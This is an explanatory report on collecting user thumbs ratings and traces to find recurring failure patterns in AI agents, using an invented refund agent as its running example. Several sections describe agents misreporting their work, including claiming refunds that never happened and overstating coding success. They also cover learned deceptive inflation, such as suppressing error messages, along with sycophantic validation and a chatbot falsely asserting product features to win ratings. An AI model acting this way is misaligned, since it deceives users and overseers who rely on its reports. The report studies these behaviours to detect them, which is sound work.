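# Learning failure patterns in AI agents from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

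## What is rated, and what counts as a failure pattern

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls outside tools, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Many agent products let users rate what the agent did as good or bad by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies collect these ratings because they cost almost nothing and come from the people who use the agent. Learning failure patterns means using individual ratings to find the mistakes an agent makes repeatedly, so that someone can fix them.

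Customer service is a common setting for this work. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a food-delivery company's agent, reports that customer service agents already resolve a substantial share of conversations from start to finish. Such an agent reads the request, checks the order's status, follows the company's written procedure, and then refunds or compensates the customer, or hands them to a human. The running example below is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The shop, the agent and all of its numbers are invented.

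### A run, its trace and its rating

A run is one attempt by an agent at one user's task, from the request to the last action. A trace is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and errors. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, reports that traces usually include the inputs and results of each operation, with details such as timing and cost. Fewer include the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions it acted under.

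Jiang and colleagues write a run as the sequence (x₀, o₁, a₁, y₁, …, o_T, a_T, y_T, z). Here x₀ is the state of the order at the start. At each step t, the agent observes o_t and takes an action a_t, and the tool or environment returns y_t. The last item, z, is the business outcome. It is separate from the agent's messages because an agent can write that it has refunded a customer when no money has moved.

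A short trace from the invented shop might look like this:

| Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports that a blender arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order. Result: one blender, $80, delivered 34 days ago. |
| 3 | The agent fetches the returns policy. Result: refunds within 30 days of delivery. |
| 4 | The agent replies that the return period has ended and that it cannot issue a refund. |

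The customer then rates the last reply by pressing the thumbs-down button under it. Users can rate a message, as in this example, a single action, or a whole run, depending on where the product puts the buttons.

### What the click leaves open

This trace has several possible explanations, and the customer would give the same rating in each case. Perhaps the shop allows 60 days for damaged goods, and the agent fetched the wrong policy at step 3. Perhaps the agent fetched the right document, but whoever wrote it forgot the rule about damage. The order system may have stored the wrong delivery date. Or perhaps the 30-day limit applies to cracked blenders too, and the agent was right.

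A customer may not see where a run went wrong. If the agent fetched the wrong policy at step 3, its refusal at step 4 was reasonable given that policy, but the customer sees only the refusal. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one that introduces the error responsible for the eventual failure. Later steps often look worse because they build on its mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the rest of the run on failed attempts to recover.

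The step that caused a failure is hard to identify even with a complete trace. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested several methods on runs that had certainly failed. GPT-4o, given the whole trace at once, picked the decisive step in 6% to 28% of runs, depending on the dataset. Their own method, which analyses the internal signals of a small open model, picked it in 23% to 62%. In the main comparison of an earlier benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the best method found the step in about 26% of runs in one set and 9% in the other. These are old or small models, and a current frontier model may well do better. But all of these methods were given the trace of a run that had certainly failed, whereas a thumbs-down alone includes no trace and does not establish that the run failed.

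Finding the step still leaves the cause open. Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures by what needs repair:

- the model made a wrong decision although its instructions and tools were sound;
- the written procedure or the prompt was wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent;
- a tool, or the software that connects the model to its tools, misbehaved;
- the evaluator that reported the failure was mistaken;
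- the infrastructure broke down, for example through a timeout.

Only failures of the first kind lead to changes in the model. Retraining the invented agent because of a gap in the shop's policy document would teach it to work around the document, and the gap would remain. A procedure may have changed on the day the failures began without causing them, so Jiang and colleagues replay the run where they can, varying the model, the procedure and the tools separately.

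The user may also be wrong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a company's handbook requires Finance to approve refunds and to record the approval in a tracking system. The user says that Finance approved a refund by phone that morning but nobody has recorded it yet, and asks the agent to confirm the refund to the customer. A correct agent declines, but this user could easily give it a thumbs-down, or give a thumbs-up to an agent that broke the rule.

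User satisfaction therefore cannot define failure. A run fails when the agent does something that the facts of the case and the operator's rules at the time did not allow, or fails to do something they required. The timing matters because the shop may later change its rules, such as its return period. Jiang and colleagues accordingly treat low satisfaction as a weak signal. It can make a conversation more suspicious, but only evidence in the record can confirm a failure. A reviewer may also return a verdict of "expected" or "inconclusive".

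### Visible and hidden failures

A failure is visible if the user can notice it while rating, and hidden otherwise. If the agent refunds a customer's blender but calls it a toaster and quotes the wrong price, the customer can see the mistakes. If the payment system rejects the refund but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

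*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk to show that a fault in an agent's run may not change its final reply. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate, and then reply. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply identical. For instance, refunding the right amount without checking eligibility produced the same message as a proper refund. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged the runs with unchanged replies exactly as often as the correct originals, because the text it read was the same.

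Mohammadi calls a fault "silent" if the final refund or escalation is still correct, and "loud" if the fault makes it wrong. A loud fault can still be hidden from the user. In some of the simulated runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but quoted the right one in its reply. This mismatch was a side effect of how Mohammadi inserted the faults, and an actual agent on the same desk stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. Even so, the silent/loud distinction is worth keeping separate from the visible/hidden one, which depends on what the user could see.

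Hidden failures also occur outside refund simulations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false or unsupported claims that coding agents made about their own work, and classifies 235 of them (69.3%) as overstated success. In one case, an agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, but the page still requested only 100. Software monitoring may miss such failures too. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that faulty runs in multi-agent systems often finish without any hard error signal.

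### From one failure to a pattern

A failure pattern is a kind of mistake that recurs across runs and that someone can describe and recognise in a new run. "The agent applies the ordinary return period to goods that arrived damaged" is a failure pattern, because a reviewer could look for more cases of it in new traces. "The agent refused a refund for one cracked blender" is too narrow, since it describes a single event. "The agent gives bad answers" is so broad that two reviewers would hardly agree on which runs it covers.

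Real examples are similarly specific. Jiang and colleagues mention an agent that follows the procedure for a missing item when the whole order failed to arrive, and an agent that claims to have contacted a courier when it had not. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) has a category for wrong payment methods and amounts, which includes refunds sent to the wrong destination. Such a pattern describes what goes wrong but not why. The damaged-goods pattern, for example, could be caused by the model in some runs and by a badly written policy in others.

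Patterns can also be broader. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand from three models doing file, text, spreadsheet and database tasks. Roig started without a list of categories, noted each behaviour when it first appeared, and checked whether it recurred. Roig found four families of failure: acting before checking the facts, replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under a heavy workload. These families are useful for comparing models but too broad to point a shop's engineers to a particular fix.

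The approach assumes that failures recur. We have some reason to expect this in a single product, where the same model, tools and instructions handle similar requests every day. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sets out to show that failures within one fixed system are limited in kind and tend to repeat. An operator still has to check whether its own agent's failures recur, and what share of them do.

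### Diagnosis and reward

An operator can use the same thumbs-down for two different purposes. One is diagnosis, where the rating prompts people to open the trace. Often with the help of other language models, they establish whether the run failed, find the step and the cause, look for similar runs and fix whatever is at fault. They can also search runs that users did not dislike. *Insights Generator* (2026) has a language model read samples of 50 to 200 traces for obvious failures, runs that finish but do the job poorly, and steps that the agent should have taken but didn't.

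When developers use ratings as a reward, they turn clicks into numbers and train the agent to score higher. They may use the ratings directly, or first train a reward model, which predicts how good people will find a response, and then train the agent to score well on those predictions. Neither method requires anyone to find out why a particular user was unhappy. The agent shifts towards whatever tends to get thumbs-up, which may be better service or something else, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

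A mistaken click does less harm in diagnosis than as reward, because in diagnosis someone establishes what happened before acting on the click. If the customer with the blender was wrong about the return period, the reviewer loses a few minutes and closes the case. When ratings are used as reward, the same click penalizes a correct refusal. Diagnosis can still lead to training. Jiang and colleagues train their model on its own failures, but only after a review has confirmed the failure, traced it to the model and produced a checked correction.

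### Where the buttons came from

Using ratings as rewards is the older approach for learning agents. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent uses the key presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in situation s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Nineteen others trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The car acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. When nobody pressed a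 key, the agent learned nothing, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. Earlier examples of this approach included robotic dogs that learned tricks by clicker training and Cobot, a software agent in an online text world. Knox and Stone's method relied on a trainer who watched closely and responded at once. They left for later work tasks in which behaviour is hidden or results arrive late, a category that includes refunds.

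Recommender systems made rating an everyday habit, but they used ratings to learn people's tastes rather than to fix what was rated. GroupLens, a system from 1994, let readers of Usenet discussion groups score articles from one to five and used the scores to predict what else they would like. Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs in 2017, and a thumbs-down on a film still recorded a viewer's taste. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it put thumbs beside the answers, where a click could express taste, report an error or both. Ratings of agents have the same ambiguity, and agents also take long sequences of actions that the user may never see.

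### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the invented refund agent completes 100,000 runs in a month and each run receives at most one rating. The agent succeeds in 88,000 runs and fails visibly in 7,000. It fails in a hidden way in the other 5,000, telling the customer that it has made a refund when it has not. The shop would see only the bottom row of the table, because filling in the rows above it requires knowing the true outcome of every run.

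| True outcome (invented figures) | Runs | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Unrated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 88,000 | 440 | 2,640 | 84,920 |
| Visible failure | 7,000 | 560 | 35 | 6,405 |
| Hidden failure | 5,000 | 40 | 85 | 4,875 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,040 | 2,760 | 96,200 |

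## Collecting the ratings and the record behind them

Customers rated 3,800 of the refund agent's 100,000 runs. The way a product asks for ratings partly determines how many the operator gets and what it can learn from them. The operator has to choose what users rate, which users to ask, when to ask them and how many questions to include. It also has to store each rating with enough information for a reviewer to find the run.

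### What users rate

A rating on a single message shows the reviewer where in the trace to start looking. In the blender example, a thumbs-down on the refusal at step 4 leads quickly to the policy lookup at step 3. Message ratings are a weaker measure of the outcome, because a customer can like every message and still not get the money. A rating of the whole run measures the outcome better, but the reviewer may have to read the entire trace to find the failure. *Beyond Turing* (2019), a paper on judging dialogue systems by their users' opinions, proposes thumbs ratings for both the individual turns and the overall dialogue.

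Rating single actions is the most precise option, if users can see the actions. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public chatbot whose users could click on a message to see the search query and the document behind it. In a related experiment, paid workers identified whether the search query, the search results or the final reply was at fault, and wrote a better version of that part. Training on these corrections helped more than training on corrections to the final reply only. It raised one model's share of good responses from 33.2% to 42.0%, compared with 40.3% for final-reply corrections, and a second model's share from 49.3% to 56.7%, compared with 52.2%.

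Rating single actions therefore suits agents whose work the user already inspects, such as a coding agent that proposes file edits. For the refund agent, it makes more sense to put rating buttons under each message and ask one question about the whole run.

### When to ask

Asking users immediately means they do not have to rely on memory, as *Beyond Turing* points out. But it cannot reveal the refund agent's 5,000 hidden failures. To find those, the shop could ask customers again a few days after a promised refund was due.

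A user's late answer has to be linked to the original run. Datadog's *End-User Feedback*, the documentation of a monitoring product, describes a "join key" that connects feedback to an outside item such as a task or an incident report. The shop could use its refund number as the key. Sometimes the operator can learn the outcome without asking the user. Langfuse's *User Feedback*, the documentation of a tool for recording traces, shows how a company's own software can add a score to a trace once a support ticket closes or goes to a human. The shop's payment records would similarly show whether the refund went through.

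Users should also be able to change their ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined the product's feedback buttons. They found that users could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned something new. When a user changes a rating, the system should keep the old one alongside the new one. A thumbs-up on Monday followed by a thumbs-down on Friday suggests that the user found a problem in between, which is useful to a reviewer looking for hidden failures.

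### Volunteers or a random sample

Most products display the thumbs buttons and wait for users to click them. This takes little effort and doesn't interrupt users, but it collects ratings only from people who notice the buttons and choose to use them. Among 78 of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they did not know the features existed. Daily users were also more likely than others to use the thumbs.

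An operator can instead choose runs at random and ask those users directly for a rating. It can then calculate a response rate and compare the runs of users who answered with the runs of those who did not. But prompts interrupt people, so the operator can use them on only a small share of runs.

The shop with the refund agent might want both volunteered ratings and ratings from a random sample. Volunteers gave a thumbs-down to 560 visible failures in a month. Suppose the shop also asks 2,000 randomly chosen customers for a rating and 40% answer, regardless of how their run went. About 7% of those 800 runs, or 56, would be visible failures. Volunteered ratings supply ten times as many cases to investigate, while the random sample better shows how common dissatisfaction is.

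### How much to ask

Clicking a thumb takes a second, picking a reason code (a category that explains the rating) takes a little longer, and writing a comment takes longer still. *BlenderBot 3* collected these in sequence. After a thumbs-down, users chose among "off topic / ignoring me", "nonsensical / incorrect", "rude / inappropriate", "looks like spam / ads" and "other". The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

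Reason codes should fit the product. For a refund agent, useful codes might include "it got a fact wrong", "it did not do what it promised", "it took too long" and "I disagree with the shop's rules". The last one lets an unhappy customer object to the 30-day limit without reporting a mistake by the agent. Codes are easy to count, but they only cover problems that the designer expected, so the list also needs an "other" option and a comment box. Comments can also contain information that a model would not find alone. In tests with deliberately corrupted responses, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that revisions resolved the problem more often when they drew on the user's feedback.

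It is less certain how many people an extra question drives away. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity tripled when the company tested thumbs in place of five stars. But Netflix attributes the rise to people understanding what thumbs were for, so the result does not isolate the effect of a finer scale. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had at some point used ChatGPT's thumbs and 29% had written a comment. That gap fits the idea that fewer people take part when asked for a comment, but the survey relied on recollection and was not an experiment. An operator can measure the loss on its own product by showing the longer form to a random half of its users. Either way, it should save the click before the second question appears, so that the rating is kept if someone abandons the form.

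Users may also put more effort into feedback if they can see that it had an effect. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that one obstacle to good feedback is that users cannot easily verify whether a conversational agent has taken in a correction. Only 11.2% of the people who had written comments to OpenAI told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they had received any follow-up.

### How many users respond

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports one of the few published first-hand participation rates for agents, from a study of a coding agent inside Google. The 372 sampled developers, who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks, used the thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%, so a participation rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

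Surveys do somewhat better. The Government Digital Service, the British government's digital unit, describes two pilots of an assistant that answers questions about public services in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It analysed 576 surveys from a web pilot with 10,136 users (about 6%) and 45 from an app pilot with 641 (about 7%). The response rates may be higher than these shares, as some users may not have received an invitation. The finding that 73% of app users found the assistant useful rests on 45 people, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points even if those 45 were typical.

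People who have agreed to give feedback behave differently. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants were to rate every analysis they completed. They submitted 96 ratings over 111 conversations. The share of analyses rated was probably higher than 96 out of 111, because one analysis could take several conversations.

| Product | How users gave feedback | Feedback received | Share |
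|---|---|---:|---:|
| Google's coding agent (Nam and colleagues) | Volunteered thumbs, by turn | about 200 of 36,000 | 0.6% |
| The same agent | Volunteered thumbs, by conversation | about 120 of 6,300 | 2% |
| GOV.UK Chat, web (Government Digital Service) | Survey, by user | 576 of 10,136 | 6% |
| GOV.UK Chat, app | Survey, by user | 45 of 641 | 7% |
| Clinical genomics agent | Agreed ratings, per conversation | 96 for 111 | 86% |

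The invented refund agent's rate of 3.8% of runs is higher than the 2% of conversations at Google. The 76% in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey does not belong in the table because it is the share of people who had ever used the thumbs. Cooper and Zafiroglu also recruited some respondents through a screening survey that asked about feedback, which would raise the figure.

### The record to store

The table below sets out a record for the customer with the cracked blender.

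| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-down | Nobody knows that the customer objected. |
| Unit | Message, step 4 | Reviewers cannot tell a disliked sentence from a failed run. |
| Reason code | "It got a fact wrong" | Reviewers must open each trace to separate mistakes from complaints about the rules. |
| Raw comment | "I told you it came broken" | Problems that fit no code disappear into "other". |
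| Trace identifier | Run 58213 | Nobody can find out what the agent did. |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy | Model 7, prompt 41, order tool 3, policy 12 | Engineers cannot tell whether a failure came before or after a fix. |
| Times of the run and the rating | 3 March, 14:02 and 14:05 | Reviewers cannot match failures to an outage, or tell whether a refund was already due. |
| Pseudonymous account | Customer K90 | Ten clicks by one angry customer look like ten customers. |
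| How the shop obtained the rating | Volunteered, button under message | A change in how the shop asks looks like a change in the agent. |

The trace identifier has to reach the user's browser before the user can rate a reply. Databricks' developer guide *Collect user feedback* describes the usual sequence. The server creates an identifier while handling the request and sends it to the browser with the reply. When the user clicks a rating button, the browser returns the identifier with the rating. If the reply appears word by word, Databricks' design sends the identifier only at the end, so the buttons must stay inactive until then.

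Operators easily forget to record the versions, because everyone on the team knows which one is running at the time. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, a page of guidance for companies that run agents, lists collecting ratings without prompt versions as a common mistake, since nobody can then attribute a change in quality to a change in the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a research dataset of real sessions with coding agents, shows how this can happen. Between its April and September 2026 releases, a measure of the agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, while the number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions from one agent, Claude Code, fell from 85% to 68.8%. The agents may have improved, but the totals alone cannot separate improvement from a different mix of agents and projects.

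The account field helps the operator find people who rate in bad faith. *BlenderBot 3* summarises an experiment in which half of the users supplying training data were trolls. Ordinary training on this data gave the model an error rate of 31%. Removing examples that looked suspicious on their own reduced the rate to 19%, and also considering each user's other examples reduced it to 12%. A method that relied only on user histories left it at 23%.

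The refund agent example shows the mistake that the last field prevents. Volunteers gave 3,800 ratings, of which 1,040 (27%) were thumbs-down. If the shop adds the 800 answers from its random sample, and those customers give a thumbs-down only to the 56 visible failures, the combined share falls to 24%. A manager who saw only the total might credit the engineers with an improvement, although the agent has not changed.

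### Feedback without a button

Users who never rate anything may still react to what an agent did. Implicit feedback is a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that an analyst reads from what the user says or does next. With agents it includes:

- **corrections**, as when a customer replies that the blender arrived broken and the agent has applied the wrong rule;
- **rephrasing**, when the user makes the same request again in other words;
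- **undone edits and rejected actions**, when a developer reverses an agent's change to the code or refuses to let it run a command;
- **interruptions**, when the user stops the agent before it has finished;
- **abandonment and escalation**, when the user leaves or asks for a human.

Software can directly log when a user undoes an edit or asks for a human, but such behavior is hard to interpret. A customer who leaves after one reply may have given up or may have found the answer, and a developer may undo a good edit because the plan has changed.

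Messages take more work to interpret, and operators increasingly use a language model to do it. Nam and colleagues had a model rate the sentiment of each message that followed a reply from Google's coding agent, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Developers often paste in error logs, and the model at first systematically misclassified these as anger. The researchers therefore had a model extract the developer's own words and repeated the rating on those. About 7% of all turns then counted as negative and 1% as positive, which is more than 13 times the share with thumbs ratings. The automatic labels matched those of two researchers in 75% of a hand-labelled sample, and in 85% for the negative class.

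Judging messages by sentiment misses polite complaints. "The blender was already cracked when it arrived" is calm, but it is a serious objection if the agent has just refused a refund on the grounds that the item was undamaged. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, addresses this by giving the model the result the user wanted, the code changes and the agent's messages. The model must then decide whether the user's latest message interrupts, corrects or redirects the agent, or does none of these, and explain in one sentence which part of the message supports that decision. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must not judge by tone alone, and a question can count as pushback if it casts doubt on the agent's choice.

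Researchers disagree on what counts as feedback, which greatly affects the totals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for information that the reply left out. By that definition, 30 of the 34 second messages they labelled in one public set of chats contained feedback. *SWE-WhatIf* excludes requests for information and new facts that the agent could not have known, while *SWE-chat* treats supplying missing information as a correction. The narrower rule in *SWE-WhatIf* is better for finding failures. A customer who first mentions the crack after being refused a refund is giving the agent a new fact, but if the crack was in the first message, as in the example, the same words are a complaint about a mistake.

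Automatic labels also need checking. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in a set of conversations. Of the messages it flagged as feedback, 61% were also marked as feedback by people, and it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models should do better. But the task is also hard for people. Two of the researchers had an agreement score of 0.60 on the detailed categories, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

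A model that labels customers' messages as "complaint" or "no complaint" should also have a third option, "unclear". A customer who writes "ok" after a refusal may accept the decision or may have lost patience. Without the third label, the model has to guess, and the guess is recorded as if it were an observation. Messages labeled "unclear" stay out of both counts, and reviewers can read a sample of them to check for missed complaints. The operator should store each automatic label in the same kind of record as a click, with the name and version of the model that produced it. Databricks' format has a source field for this purpose, which shows whether a label came from a human, a language model or code.

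### Consent, retention and redaction

A rating can expose personal information because it leads reviewers to read the conversation and the record of the agent's actions. The refund agent's traces contain names, addresses, purchases and perhaps parts of card numbers. Customers may not realise that giving a rating could let a stranger see these details.

Before the first message, *BlenderBot 3* showed adults in the United States a cover page that described the research, and required them to accept terms that allowed the release of selected conversations with identifying details removed. They could untick a box to exclude a particular conversation. GOV.UK Chat has reduced its introduction for new users to three messages, one of which explains how the service uses conversation data. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, Anthropic trained the language model but has no access to users'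 questions, because the model runs in accounts that the government controls. The service also filters out government web pages that are likely to contain personal data before the assistant can search them, but users can still type personal details into a question.

Consent is less clear when researchers collect conversations from public places, because someone who makes a file public has not necessarily agreed to a study of how they talk to an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Developers who had opted in to sharing their logs provided 5,785 of them, and the other 14,789 came from chat histories that the researchers found in public code repositories.

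Rating a conversation can also change how long a company keeps it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, notes that rated conversations are stored longer than ordinary ones, which made it possible to study trends over time. An operator has good reason to keep them longer, since it may need an old trace to check whether a failure has returned. But it should disclose this next to the rating button, where users decide whether to rate.

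Redaction means removing personal details from a trace before people or models analyse it. Removing too much destroys evidence. Deleting every date from the blender trace would hide that 34 days had passed, and deleting every amount would make a wrong refund look correct. The shop can instead replace names, addresses and account numbers with consistent codes, and keep the amounts, dates and product types. It should store the key linking codes to real customers separately and let very few people access it. If a customer asks, the shop can also use the key to find and delete their traces, comments and any test cases built from them.

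Some privacy measures limit what researchers can learn. In the clinical genomics trial, the researchers chose not to read the participants' conversations, so they could not tell whether an unrated conversation was a missing response or outside the study.

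## Which failures users miss, excuse or misreport

Even when the shop collects ratings carefully, they can be wrong. A customer may be unable to see that the agent failed, or may press thumbs-down because a correct answer was disappointing. These errors do not cancel out as ratings accumulate, because each kind biases the results in the same direction every time.

### Failures that draw no complaint

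Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users react when a chatbot fails. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failed conversations and gave one in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

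Potts and Sudhof use "invisible" more broadly than "hidden", because they also count failures that users noticed but did not mention. Their most common category is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. Two other common categories are closer to hidden failures. In one, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In the other, it answers a slightly different request than the user made, plausibly enough that the user doesn't object.

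The 79% may overstate how often an agent's users stay silent. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, and so wrote nothing after seeing the reply. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The labels also come from language models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases, but they could both be wrong in some of them.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the remaining failures were almost bound to be invisible because no user saw the new answers.

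### Rating only what is on the screen

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what happens when people judge an agent that they can only partly observe. One of their examples is ChatGPT, whose users press the thumbs buttons without seeing the web pages that it has read. In their model, a person compares two runs and tends to prefer the one that seems more valuable. How valuable a run seems depends on what the person believes happened out of sight:

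G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the actual run and O(s) is the part of it that the user sees. The sum covers every run s′ that the user thinks possible, B is the probability the user assigns to s′, and G is the true value of s′. G_obs(s) is therefore the value the user expects the run to have. If it is higher than G(s), the difference is the user's overestimation error.

Suppose that, for the refund agent's customers, a completed refund is worth 1 and a false promise of a refund is worth −1. An honest message that the payment system rejected the refund and a colleague will take over is worth 0. If customers believe that 95% of promised refunds arrive, any promise, true or false, seems to them to be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. A false promise therefore looks better than the honest message, and customers overestimate its value by 1.90. The honest message would look better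 only if customers thought that more than half of the agent's promises were false.

Training on such judgments favors the agent that looks best to users. Lang and colleagues prove that if this agent is not actually the best one, it must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both, compared with the best agent. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because users overestimate it more. In overjustification, users underestimate it less, but only because it gives up real value to make a good impression. The proof assumes that what happens in a run fully determines what the user sees.

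The paper gives the example of an agent that installs software and leaves a log for the user. If users too readily take a log without error messages as a sign of success, the agent learns to suppress error messages. If they are too suspicious of a silent log, the agent learns to print long logs that users would rather not read. Similarly, a refund agent might quote pages of the refund policy to show that it had checked it.

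The proof concerns training, but the blind spot also affects diagnosis. A reviewer who reads only the runs with a thumbs-down will rarely find a false promise, because customers rated it as if it were probably true.

One remedy is to account for what users cannot see when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four, while the adjusted method found it in three. But the method requires knowing exactly what users believe, which no operator does. It also cannot always separate two outcomes that look identical to the user, because the feedback reveals only their average value. Someone therefore has to check what users cannot see. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily collected ratings with a few that are harder to obtain, from people who see the full run. For the refund agent, checking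 the payment records would supply much of the missing information.

### Rating again when the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ratings change when people find out what happened. They recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

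Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome, a method the paper calls hindsight simulation. A language model playing a customer gave the ratings used in training, but people gave the ratings in the table.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
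| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots equally well before they knew the outcome. A manager comparing those ratings would have had no reason to choose the second, although the first left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For the first chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the immediate rating and the actual benefit. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

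Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the participants weren't spending their own money on a television, so the size of the drop may be different in a real shop. But when participants gave their first rating, they knew as little about the outcome as a customer who has just read that a refund is on its way.

Asking customers to rate the agent again later is most useful when only they learn the outcome, such as whether a replacement part fits. Even then, they may blame the agent for problems it didn't cause, such as a courier losing their parcel.

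### Politeness

Some users see the failure and forgive it. For example, someone who doesn't like to complain may give a thumbs-up to an agent that apologised warmly but achieved nothing.

There is little direct evidence that users excuse failures out of politeness. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022), a study of people using conversational agents, found that more agreeable people gave higher ratings. Politeness could explain this, but agreeable people may also have had more pleasant conversations. The study did not test how people rate an obvious failure.

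In the invented figures, 595 customers rated a visible failure and 35 of them, about 6%, gave a thumbs-up. The clicks alone do not show whether these customers were being kind, pressed the wrong button or were content with an apology. To investigate, the shop could take runs in which the customer knew the refund had failed, ask a random half "How did the agent do?" and ask the rest "Did you get the refund you were owed?" If many more customers reported a problem when asked the second question, politeness would be a likely explanation.

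The factual question is probably better, because kindness is less likely to affect the answer. Where the same people rate often, as with a coding agent, the operator can also compare each rating with that person's usual ratings. This would not help the shop much, since few customers ask for refunds often enough to have a usual rating.

### Agreement and refusal

Users also tend to like being told that they are right. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions received more thumbs-up than the average conversation. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, where the model emphatically confirms what the user already thinks. The study rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe in only 0.076% of conversations.

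Hindsight does not always correct these ratings, because a later rating can reveal a failure only if the user eventually recognises it as one. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of those the study identified went on believing them. By contrast, users who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted often regretted it at once.

For the refund agent, the same tendency would penalise correct refusals and reward undeserved refunds. The evidence on refusals is mixed. Liu and colleagues read messages praising a chatbot and found that some users were thanking it for not refusing an improper request. Some seemed to be using praise to encourage the model to go further. But the researchers found refusals no more often among replies that drew complaints than among other replies.

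That second result is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues compared groups of 1,000 replies and fewer than 1% of WildChat replies were refusals. Each group therefore contained fewer than ten refusals, too few to detect a moderate difference. An agent that enforces a returns policy also has to refuse much more often than a general chatbot, and its refusals cost people money.

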